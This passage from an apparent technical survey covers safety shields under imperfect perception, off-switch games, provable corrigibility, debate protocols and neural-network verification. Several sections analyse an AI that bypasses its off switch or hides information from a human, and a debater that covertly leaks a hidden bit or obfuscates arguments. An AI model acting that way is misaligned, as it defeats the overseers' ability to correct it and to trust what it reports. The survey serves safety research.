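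On a maze with 101 states, this reduced the computing time from 598 to 55 seconds. The paper claims that the method handles environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than earlier ones, but the state counts it reports show a smaller gain. The largest world for which the older method finished had 10,368 states, and the largest one with a reported size that the new method solved had 49,235, which is about five times as many. (One further world was solved only by the new method, but the paper doesn't give its total size.)

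The theorem on avoiding bad states doesn't ensure that the regional shields always share a permitted action. On the two-cell strip with a pit at each end, suppose each cell is its own region. The first shield permits only a step right and the second only a step left, so a robot that can't tell which cell it is in has no permitted move. A shield for the whole strip would have marked the set {1, 2} in advance and, where possible, kept the robot out of that situation.

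### When a neural network reads the sensor

Set-based shields require a list of the readings that are possible in each state. This list is hard to write if the readings come from a neural network that interprets camera images, because the network may make almost any mistake. If every reading can occur in every state, readings never rule out any of the states in the set.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to obtain smaller sets of possible states. Its example is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimates which of 15 states the aircraft is in, each a combination of one of five sideways positions and one of three headings. Conformal prediction replaces this single estimate with a set that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95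 per cent. The shield then permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

To build the sets, the engineers need calibration images whose true states they know. Each image gets an error score, which is high if the network gave the true state a low probability. With 99 such images, the set for a new image contains every state that, if true, would give an error score no higher than the 95th lowest of the 99. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its true state is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking. That score is therefore among the lowest 95, and the true state is in the set, with probability 0.95. This holds however poor the network is, although a poor network produces larger sets.

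This argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration images and the new one is equally likely. A shield can break that assumption by changing where the aircraft goes. If the network is unreliable near the edge of the taxiway, and the aircraft is there more often than in the calibration images, the sets will miss the true state more often than the guarantee allows. Scarbro and colleagues took their images from random positions in a simulator. They write that a safety guarantee for single actions would be straightforward if the calibration data matched the states visited under the shield, but they leave a proof to future work. They suggest repeatedly collecting new data with the shield in place and recalibrating.

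Even with matching data, the 95 per cent guarantee applies to a single image and, like a per-action risk limit, doesn't extend to a whole run. If misses were independent, there would be about a 79 per cent chance that at least one of 30 sets missed the true state.

In the taxiing experiments, higher coverage reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far, but the larger sets more often left the shield with no action to permit. The aircraft completed more runs at 95 per cent coverage than with a shield that used the network's single estimate, but fewer at 99 and 99.5 per cent because it got stuck so often.

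A follow-up paper, *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026), addresses the problem of changing routes. Its method estimates how likely each reading is in each state, rather than one error rate for all images. These probabilities don't depend on how often the aircraft visits the state. The method computes a confidence interval for each one, as robust shields do for transition probabilities.

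The shield then tracks a range of beliefs. In the paper's worked example, the agent is in state 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise in state 2. It receives a reading that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2, which raises the probability of state 1 to between 0.54 and 0.87. The shield permits an action that is safe only in state 1 if the designer requires a 0.5 probability of safety, but not if the requirement is 0.6.

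The method's guarantee covers a finite horizon and holds only if the true reading probabilities lie within the intervals. A change in the weather could move them outside those intervals. The method also needs a lot of computation, and the version with a proof doesn't scale to the largest of the four test problems. Scarbro and Mangal offer a version based on sampled beliefs that needs less computation but doesn't have the same guarantee.

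### Delayed readings

A delayed sensor also hides the current state, even if every reading is correct. On the strip without slips, this does no harm, because the robot can again count its moves. When outcomes vary, counting moves no longer gives the exact position. If a left step may cover one cell or two, and the latest reading, taken two left steps ago, shows cell 5, the robot could be in cell 1, 2 or 3.

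Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, compute shields that remain safe for observation delays up to a given maximum. The shield stores the actions taken since the last observation and allows a new action only if it is safe for everything the environment could have done since then. In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the delay. To limit this growth, the algorithm increases the delay one step at a time and discards states that are already unsafe at a shorter delay.

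In a driving simulator, the shield had to prevent a reckless car from hitting pedestrians, who could move 1 metre in any direction per half-second step. Computing the shield took 0.8 seconds with no observation delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps. With longer delays, the car braked earlier because a pedestrian might be up to 3 metres from the last observed position. Rounding positions and speeds to a grid sometimes led to states where the shield permitted no action, although the car never violated the safety requirement in these tests.

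## The off-switch game when human and AI see different things

A shield protects an agent only as well as the agent's observations allow. If a human can switch the agent off, safety also depends on what the human observes and on whether the agent leaves the switch alone. An AI with a fixed goal normally has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proved that an AI in a simple game has no reason to disable the switch if it serves a rational human's preferences and is unsure what they are.

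### The original game

A human and an AI consider a single action. The AI moves first and has three choices:

- Act, which bypasses the off switch.
- Wait, which means proposing the action and leaving the decision to the human.
- Switch itself off.

If the AI waits, the human either approves the action or switches the AI off. Both players receive U if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. The human knows U, but the AI knows only how likely each possible value is.

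Suppose U is +4 with probability 0.75 and −4 with probability 0.25. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the AI waits, a rational human approves the action when it is worth +4 and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3.

The general proof uses the same two comparisons. Waiting beats acting by the average harm the human prevents, here 0.25 × 4 = 1. It beats switching off by the average benefit of the actions the human approves, here 3. Neither amount can be negative, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. If U could be either positive or negative, both amounts are above zero and waiting is strictly better than both alternatives, even if the AI is 99 per cent sure the action is good, although it then gains less by waiting.

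The AI gains from waiting because the human's answer depends on U. If the AI were switched off at random, waiting would never be better than the best alternative.

The proof also assumes that the AI pursues the human's payoff, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem. It further assumes that the human chooses rationally, that answering does not reduce the human's payoff, and that the game ends after one round. Its most important assumption is that the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows.

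Researchers have relaxed most of these assumptions. If the human makes mistakes, the AI may do better by not asking. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives the exact limit for a common model of human error. In that model, an AI whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ defers only while |μ| is at most σ²/(2β), where β is larger when the human's choices are more random. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) points out that if questions take up the human's time, the best policy sometimes skips them. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers AIs whose code or model of human preferences contains errors, which can remove the AI's reason to accept correction.

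In this game, the guarantee holds exactly even though U is random and the AI can't observe it, so randomness alone doesn't cause a failure. But the guarantee can fail, even with a perfectly rational human, once the AI observes something the human doesn't.

### The File Deletion Game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original game's moves and shared payoff but gives each player only a partial observation, as in a POMDP. In the main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The AI obtains code for the job that suits either version 1.0 (legacy code) or version 2.0 (modern code), and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has the following payoffs.

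| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

If the AI always waits, the human decides without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so the human approves. The average payoff over all four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

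Now suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human again refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, but the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best joint policy. The table compares it with some others, assuming the human always responds to the AI's rule in the best way.

| AI's rule | Human approves on | Average payoff |
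|---|---|---|
| Run all code without asking | (never asked) | 0.5 |
| Run modern code, wait on legacy code | Version 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Always wait | Version 2.0 | 1 |
| Discard legacy code, wait on modern code | Version 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Run legacy code, wait on modern code | Version 2.0 | 1.75 |

The human gives the same answers under the best policy as when the AI always waits. The AI gains by no longer asking about legacy code, because the human wrongly refuses it on version 1.0, where it would work, and wrongly approves it on version 2.0, where it fails. A human who could also see the code would approve exactly the two good combinations. The AI could then always wait, and the average payoff would be 2.

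Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the switch may be a fault even when it earns the human a higher payoff, because the payoff function may leave out things the human cares about. A designer may then want the AI to wait even if this lowers the payoff.

They also prove that if the AI's observation adds no information about the state beyond what the human's observation provides, there is a best joint policy in which the AI always defers. This is because the human can decide at least as well as the AI could, even without seeing the whole state. For example, an AI that sees only a blurred copy of the human's screen can always defer, however little the screen shows. Conversely, if the human's observation adds nothing to the AI's, there is a best joint policy in which the AI never defers.

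The original theorem is a special case because its AI observes nothing that the human doesn't. But this condition is least likely to hold for powerful AIs, where an off switch matters most, because they may have more sensors and process data faster than the people overseeing them.

### How more information can reduce deference

A better-informed human does not always lead the AI to defer more. Garber and colleagues prove this with a variant of the game that has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

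| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the human sees only the first digit of the version number. The human refuses if it is 1 and approves if it is 2, and the AI does best by always waiting for the human's decision, for an average payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If the human sees the full number, they also approve on version 1.1, where code B is worth 3. But the human is then wrong about code A on both older versions, because they refuse it on 1.0, where it should be run, and approve it on 1.1, where it should not. The AI therefore runs code A without asking and waits only with code B. This raises the average payoff to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always waited.

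An AI can also defer less when it has less information. In another example, an AI offers to fix the bugs in a program. The AI can see whether the program has few, some or many bugs, each with probability 1/3, and only the human knows whether they are a novice or an expert.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

If there are many bugs, the AI fixes them without asking, since everyone benefits. In the other two cases it waits for the user's decision, and novices accept the fix while experts refuse it. If the AI can't tell "some" bugs from "many", it acts without asking in both cases, because experts gain 2 from the fix as often as they lose 1. It then waits in one case out of three instead of two.

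Communication can restore deference if the AI can report everything it observes. In the File Deletion Game, naming the type of code is enough. But a limited channel can make things worse. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the AI makes one of three observations. With no messages, it always waits, and with three messages, it can report each observation and again always wait. With two messages, it uses them to distinguish two rare observations and acts without asking on the common one. (With the payoffs printed in the paper, always waiting does equally well in the two-message case, but raising one of the twelve payoffs by half breaks the tie.)

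The AI may also wait less often when the human can say less. In a game with 20 equally likely states, the human can first send the AI one of two messages. The AI then waits in 8 states, acts without asking in 4 and switches itself off in 8. If the human can't send a message, the AI waits in only 4 states and switches itself off in the other 16. The paper counts this as less deference, although the AI no longer acts without asking in any state.

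Garber and colleagues show that the effects of a better-informed human and a less-informed AI also occur when the human ignores what being asked reveals (in the File Deletion Game, that the code is modern). Giving such a human more information can even lower the payoff. In one example, the human refuses a type of case that is slightly harmful on average. If the human can't distinguish it from a good type, they approve both, and the AI switches itself off in the harmful cases. This raises the average payoff from 1/3 to 1/2, so an AI that controlled what the human sees could gain by hiding information.

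### Rewarding the AI for waiting

In all these games, the AI waits only if this increases the human's payoff. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead rewards waiting directly. ("Corrigible" means that an AI accepts correction and shutdown.) The AI has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off.
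2. Access to the switch: a penalty for changing the probability that the switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the AI tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could still be achieved.
5. The task: the ordinary payoff, which always lies between −B and B.

The AI maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for breaking a higher rule. In the File Deletion Game, B is 5. If the impact penalty is always 0 or 1, weights of 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1 are enough. An AI that waits then scores at least 23 − 12 − 11 − 5 = −5, even if it lies, has a high impact and gets the worst task payoff. An AI that acts without asking scores at most −23 + 12 + 5 = −6. Waiting therefore always scores higher, whatever either player observes and however badly the human chooses.

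Similar comparisons show that the best policy never lies and never incurs an impact penalty. Nayebi concludes that the AI is exactly corrigible in one round. Partial observability doesn't affect the proof because the reward for waiting doesn't depend on the hidden state.

The payoff lost by always waiting depends on what the AI can tell the human. If the AI can't describe the code, always waiting gives a payoff of 1 instead of 7/4. If it can truthfully name the type of code, the human makes the right decision every time and the payoff is 2. The fifth objective favours such a message because the AI chooses among permitted messages by their expected task payoff. A true message can still mislead by what it omits, and Nayebi relies on the low-impact objective to penalise the AI if this could cause irreversible harm.

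The human also has to answer every question, and the model leaves out the effort this takes. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that would be safe but practically useless because it asks before it picks up a mug or touches a cushion.

Corrigibility alone doesn't ensure a good outcome either. In Nayebi's counterexample, the action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and an inattentive human approves everything. The AI waits and tells the truth, but the human approves the action and the payoff is −2. The theorem guarantees an average payoff of at least 0 only if the human always refuses the action when switching off has the higher expected payoff, and switching off is worth at least 0 on average.

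### Learned objectives and many rounds

A real system would have to learn these five scores from data, and its planning would be imperfect. It fails if it acts without asking, switches itself off, lies or incurs an impact penalty. Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure in one round is at most Cε, where ε is the planning error plus four times the error in the learned total score. C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger.

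For the weights in the example, C is 7/3. Even with perfect planning, bounding the failure probability at 1 per cent would require the learned score to be within about 0.001 of the true one, on a scale from −64 to 40. The theorem requires this accuracy for every possible history, although the paper's abstract describes the error as a mean-squared error. A neural network with a small average error can still be badly wrong in rare situations, in which case the theorem does not cover it.

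Over many rounds, an AI might break a rule now to earn larger rewards later. How much this matters depends on the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The AI multiplies a payoff's value by γ for each round it has to wait. Nayebi requires obeying each rule to beat breaking it in a single round by more than the AI could gain afterwards. If the AI also has exact scores and plans perfectly, its failure probability is 0 over any finite number of rounds.

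This condition excludes any AI that gives much weight to future rewards. The AI could later gain at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible score in a round, and the ranking of the weights makes that score more than five times the smallest margin. So 10γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, and γ must be below 1/11. A payoff two rounds ahead then counts for less than 1 per cent of its value. The paper gives a limit of 1/3, but its weights can't satisfy all the conditions at once unless γ is below 1/11. For larger values of γ, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards but doesn't prove that this preserves the margins.

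With learned scores, the bound on the failure probability also grows with the number of rounds T, roughly in proportion to γ⁻ᵀ. If γ is 1/12, the bound for ten rounds contains a factor of about 5.6 billion, so even a tiny error pushes the bound above 1, where it no longer gives any guarantee. A γ close to 1 would keep this factor small, but the condition on the margins rules out such a value.

The guarantee that the human benefits over many rounds is weaker still. Its formula applies only if the worst expected task payoff in a round without failures is at least B, the highest payoff possible. Every such round must therefore earn the maximum, and the formula then allows no error.

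In the 2025 version of the paper, Nayebi calls the method the first "implementable" framework for corrigibility. Nayebi makes more modest practical claims in the February 2026 version, calling the method a formal solution for the off-switch game and saying that it is not a "turn-key solution" for current language models.

### After someone modifies the AI

The many-round theorem covers copies the AI makes of itself, provided each copy inherits the same five objectives, but it no longer applies if an attacker rewrites those objectives. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every modified AI and environment, whether the AI will ever break the rules. The proof constructs an AI that simulates an arbitrary computer program and breaks the rules only if the program stops. Over an unlimited horizon, deciding whether this AI is safe therefore requires deciding whether the program ever stops,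 the same undecidable question as in the proofs about POMDPs.

Nayebi claims that an efficient randomized test can decide whether the probability of misbehaviour within a fixed number of steps is exactly zero. The test simulates many runs and adds noise to protect private data. The AI passes as safe if the average rate of misbehaviour is below 1/4. This works if the AI and its environment are deterministic, because the true rate is then either 0 or 1 and enough runs average out the noise. But if either involves chance, the AI could misbehave in 10 per cent of runs and would usually still pass. A lower threshold would catch this AI but could still miss rarer misbehaviour, just as 1,000 clean trials on the strip couldn't show that a slip was impossible.

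## Debate when human judgement is random

In the off-switch game, the human answers one question about a single action. But a person may be unable to judge the whole of a long contract or a large program that an AI has written. Debate is a proposed remedy in which two AIs argue about whether an answer is correct, and a judge who couldn't check the whole answer checks one small point on which they disagree. Researchers study debate as a proof system and look for rules under which the debater who defends the truth wins.

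The judge can also ask people questions, such as whether a clause is ambiguous. Computer scientists call such a source of answers an oracle, because the proof uses the answers without modelling how people arrive at them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves theorems both for oracles that always give the same answer to the same question and for oracles whose answers vary at random.

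### When every question has one answer

Suppose debater A claims that a contract passes a review of T steps, some of which require a human judgement, and debater B disputes this. With fixed answers, the debate has three stages:

1. A writes out the result of every step.
2. B points to one step that A got wrong.
3. The judge checks that step against the earlier results it depends on, and asks a person if necessary. A wins if the step is right, and B wins if it is wrong.

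If the contract really passes, A can write out the true results, and B has no error to point to. If it doesn't, at least one of A's steps must be wrong, because correct steps would have led to the correct conclusion. B can find that step by carrying out the review itself. The honest debater therefore always wins, and the judge needs at most one human judgement, however many steps the review has.

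The theorem assumes that both debaters can predict what people would answer. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the review takes, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the original 2018 debate proposal, the honest debater could also need unlimited computing power.

### When answers vary

People disagree, and the same person may answer differently on another day. In the second theorem, the oracle therefore returns "yes" with a probability that depends on the question, and each answer is independent of the others.

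Random human judgement breaks the simple protocol. If 75 per cent of people would call a clause ambiguous, "yes" and "no" are both possible results of that step, and B can't call either one an error. A could therefore write out a review in which people give the answer that suits A every time. Each step would be possible, although the whole sequence might be extremely unlikely.

In the new protocol, A states probabilities instead of answers, and the debaters draw each result by lot:

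1. A states the probability p that the next result is "yes".
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. If this number is at most p, the result is "yes". Otherwise it is "no".
4. B may stop the debate by objecting to p. The judge then collects many human answers to that question. B wins if their average differs from p by more than a set tolerance, and A wins otherwise.

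If B never objects, the last result decides the debate. Neither debater can rig the draw, because the combined number is uniformly distributed as long as one debater's number is.

In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, debater A reviews studies on caffeine and learning. A leaves out one study and states that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in that study's method. If debater B objects, the judge asks human raters, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

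### Small errors over many steps

The judge can't measure a probability exactly, so A can misstate each one slightly. Errors of order 1/T per step can add up to a very different verdict after T steps. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and passes only if a person approves every one, and each clause has a 0.998 probability of approval. The contract then passes with probability 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.14. If A states a probability of 1 for every clause, the contract passes for certain, although each statement is off by only 0.002.

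The theorem therefore adds a Lipschitz condition with a constant K. If the probability of each answer changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the final verdict must change by at most K times that amount. (In safe exploration, a similar constant limited how much the danger could differ between neighbouring states.) For the contract whose clauses must all pass, K is 1,000. If the review instead consisted of asking one person about one randomly chosen clause, K would be about 1. For a majority vote among T answers, K can reach about 0.8√T, or about 25 for 1,001 answers, when opinion is evenly divided.

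The protocol sets d = 150K and a tolerance of 1/(4d). Its proof treats the debate as a run of the review with slightly different people, who answer with the probabilities A stated. An honest B objects to any serious misstatement, so the stated probabilities almost always stay within 1/d of the true ones. The Lipschitz condition then means that the verdict's probability shifts by at most K/d, or 1/150.

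The theorem applies to reviews that give the right verdict with probability above 2/3. When the right verdict is "yes", the proof subtracts 1/150 from 2/3, then allows a 2 per cent chance that A's estimates are off and another 2 per cent chance that the judge's sample is misleading. An honest A still wins with probability (2/3 − 1/150) × 0.98², or about 0.63. When the right verdict is "no", an honest B wins with probability 0.60, so the theorem's bound is 3/5 for both.

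| | Fixed answers | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater wins | Always | With probability at least 3/5 |
| Human judgements | At most 1 | Of order K² |
| Honest debater's work | Of order T log T | Of order K²T log T |
| Condition on the review | None | Lipschitz constant K |

Most of the drop from 1 to 3/5 comes from the review, which may give the wrong verdict a third of the time even without a debate. If the review were right 99 per cent of the time, the honest debater would have at least a 92 per cent chance of winning by the same calculation.

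### The cost in human judgements

When B objects, the judge collects 192d² ln 100 answers. For K = 1, d is 150, which gives about 20 million answers. The judge needs this many because the tolerance is 1/600. In the caffeine example, the judge would have to tell whether 75.0 or 75.2 per cent of people see a flaw in one study.

A more careful proof, using Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on sampling error), would need only 3.3 million answers for the same reliability. Setting d to 15K as well reduces this to about 33,000, and the honest debater still wins with probability at least 0.54.

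These savings don't change how the number of human answers required grows with K. For the majority vote with K = 25, the paper's formula requires about 12 billion answers to settle one disputed step, although the vote needs only 1,001. For the contract with K = 1,000, it requires about 20 trillion, while the full review needs 1,000. Whenever K is of order T, the check takes on the order of T² judgements, so checking the computation takes more work than doing it. Debate saves human effort on long reviews only if K grows more slowly than √T. Even for K = 1, with the paper's constants, a disputed debate saves effort only if the full review needs more than 20 million human answers.

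A 3/5 chance of the right verdict is too low for most purposes, but repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises it. About 130 debates reduce the probability of a wrong verdict to 1 per cent. If B objects in every debate and K = 1, the judge needs about 2.6 billion human answers in total.

The main result still holds when human judgement is random. If K stays fixed as the review gets longer, so does the number of human judgements. The theorem needs one more assumption than the deterministic version, and its conclusion is weaker. It has a computer-checked proof in Lean. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, this proof covers the protocol's correctness and counts only oracle queries as time. Its constants differ from those in the paper, which advises readers to trust the Lean version if in doubt. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving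 (2023) called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step".

### Mistakes that people share

Random variation averages out when the judge asks more people, but a shared mistake doesn't. If 90 per cent of people overlook a flaw in a study, a larger sample only measures that 90 per cent more precisely. A debater who correctly says the study is flawed would then lose to one who correctly predicts what people will say. The theorem guarantees only that the debate usually reaches the verdict supported by people's actual answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the oracle is wrong about some questions.

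This gap matters in practice because human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias*. A post from the UK AI Security Institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a partial remedy. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. B may choose that fraction of questions and rewrite the answers at will. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, A can then win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. An argument that depends on a single human judgement fails if B can rewrite that judgement.

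The fraction is hard to define because it depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong about only 1 per cent of the questions they normally face, but debaters trained to win could learn to ask mostly questions from that 1 per cent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns of a similar effect in research done by AI agents, where optimisation pressure shifts mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

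A commenter on the institute's post also asked how anyone could measure ε without known correct answers. The reply was that teams with more time and expertise can sometimes supply better answers, but this helps only if the researchers also know which distribution of questions to test.

### Arguments too long to write out

In the 2023 protocols, A has to produce a complete argument that people could check if they had the time. A recursive debate avoids this requirement. A splits a claim into parts, B disputes one part, A splits that part again, and so on until a person can judge what remains.

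If A is dishonest, it can exploit this by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Suppose A claims that a large number is prime and splits this into claims that the number has no factors below a million, none in the next million, and so on. A fast test may show both debaters that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor could take far too long. B then knows that one of the smaller claims is false but can't tell which one to dispute. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

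In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), B instead assigns probabilities to the parts. A has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither debater can locate the flaw, A can't gain from it. B needs only moderately more computation than A, but the guarantee is weaker than in the earlier protocols because B wins only on average over many questions, and B's winning strategy may depend on A's.

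To win, an honest A also needs a stable argument. In a stable argument, if each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of being wrong, so ρ has much the same role as K. The protocol rejects correct arguments that are too fragile. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version uses the separate probability of each part.

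*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol for the same class of problems with a guarantee for every individual question. In its example, a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and A says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, A must have wrongly listed at least a sixth of all the papers as supporting it. B can then pick a paper at random from A's list and find a false entry with probability at least 1/4, so ρ is 4. If A instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false entry could overturn it, so ρ is 50 and B can have the argument rejected as too sensitive.

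If A splits the claim d times in succession, B catches a lie with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. An honest A never loses, so a single loss shows that A lied. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, the bound is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates are enough to catch a dishonest A with 99 per cent probability. If each of the five splits produced 99 parts, checking every final question would take about 9.5 billion human judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only as a source of answers can do better than order ρᵈ on such a problem.

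Both recursive protocols again assume one fixed human answer per question. Suppose people answer the final question wrongly 1 per cent of the time, at random. An honest A then loses about 47 of the 4,700 debates, and a dishonest A may lose only about 5 more, so a single loss no longer shows that A is dishonest. If the judge asks seven people each time and takes the majority answer, the probability that an honest A loses any of the 4,700 debates falls to about 0.2 per cent. But this works only for questions on which most people agree, because when opinion is evenly split, the majority answer is also random.

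Other work in 2026 relaxes different assumptions:

- Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the judge has to read. If a circuit of a million logic gates can compute the answer, 23 bits are enough. A judge who reads bits at random gains almost nothing over one who follows a fixed rule. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves questions to a human oracle as an open problem.
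- *How to Avoid Debate* replaces the two debaters with one AI that has to convince the judge alone. This removes the assumption that two AIs are equally able and that one of them is truthful. Older proofs with a single AI don't carry over directly, because they fail when the computation consults an oracle.

### What a correct verdict leaves open

Even if the verdict is right, a debater can use the debate for another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater that has to show a bridge is unsafe. It could choose evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause.

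In the protocol for random answers, the tolerance leaves A some freedom, which A can use to reveal one hidden bit, such as whether neglect caused the damage. If the bit is 1, A raises every stated probability by a small amount Δ, and otherwise A lowers each one by Δ. As long as Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest B will almost never object, and A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the review's own answer is "yes". However, the transcript's information about the bit grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until a substantial part of the bit has been revealed. The result assumes that every step's true probability is between 0.01 and 0.99.

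For K = 1, the limit on Δ is 1/2,400. Suppose every step has a true probability of one half, and an observer knows this. The observer can guess the hidden bit with only about 51 per cent accuracy after 1,000 steps, but with about 98 per cent accuracy after 5.8 million. At this tolerance, the leak is a problem for very long debates, which are also the ones where the protocol saves human judgements.

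A tighter tolerance would reduce the leak but require more samples. Holland and colleagues instead let B object to a persistent bias over the last W steps, which makes a steady bias of 1/(d√W) detectable. This improves on the old limit only if W is above 256. With W = 10,000 and K = 1, A has to keep Δ below 1/15,000, and the observer needs about 225 million steps to reach the same accuracy. The judge may need about 600 billion samples to settle such an objection.

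The check sums the signed deviations, so it detects only a bias in one direction. If A raised and lowered the probabilities in a prearranged pattern, the deviations would cancel out over the window, but an observer who knew the pattern could still read the hidden bit. Holland and colleagues therefore claim protection only against the strategy they studied, not confidentiality of the transcript.

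## Neural policies checked one decision at a time or over whole runs

Engineers would like to show that a machine run by a neural policy stays safe by checking the policy's decisions one at a time. This works on the deterministic strip, because a network that never chooses "left" in cell 1 can never take the robot into the pit. For most machines, nobody knows a rule for single decisions that guarantees safety, and a network can pass many checks on single decisions and still cause a collision.

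### Two questions about a network

Marzari and colleagues distinguish step-wise from multi-step verification. Step-wise verification checks whether any input in a given region makes the network choose an unsafe action. For example, if a robot steers by laser distance readings and has an obstacle straight ahead, the network must never choose "forward", even if every reading is slightly off. Multi-step verification checks whether any run of the closed loop can reach an unsafe state. Each action changes the next input, so small errors can add up over a long run.

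A step-wise check needs no model of the environment. The engineer specifies a region of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and a program checks whether any input in the region produces an unsafe output. Some programs, such as Marabou, translate the network into logical constraints and search for such an input, which can take exponential time. Others, such as α,β-CROWN, compute bounds on the outputs over the whole region. If the bounds exclude every unsafe output, no input in the region can produce one. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the program splits the region and tries again. In the survey's comparison, the programs that use bounds handled large numbers of checks on reinforcement learning policies better. A sound verifier of either kind covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do.

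Some newer tools map the inputs on which a network chooses an unsafe action, though these maps still describe single decisions rather than whole runs. For one aircraft network, an exact map took 6,352 seconds to compute. A statistical method covered 90.5 per cent of the unsafe inputs in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent.

Multi-step verification is less developed. It needs a model of the environment, and the bounds on where the system might be usually get looser as the horizon grows. Only three entries in the survey's table of tools cover whole runs. One verifies learned safety certificates, another monitors a barrier function during operation, and the third computes probabilities in an MDP. Multi-step verification also lacks the standard test problems used to compare step-wise tools. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* lists one such step-wise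 problem from aviation, with ten properties and 45 networks that give 186 checks (VNN-COMP 2024).

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

These networks come from ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid other aircraft. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The designers modelled encounters as an MDP and computed a table of scores for the advisories. Even after they thinned it out, the table covered 120 million situations and took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers.

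Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. Because a single large network took 50 times as long to evaluate as the table, they trained 45 small ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network takes as input the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the "intruder"), its heading and both aircraft's speeds.

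In 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the probability of a near collision was 1.45 in 10,000 with the networks and 1.47 in 10,000 with the table. Julian and colleagues wrote that simulations can't guarantee correct behaviour in every state and suggested formal verification as a possible way to certify the networks.

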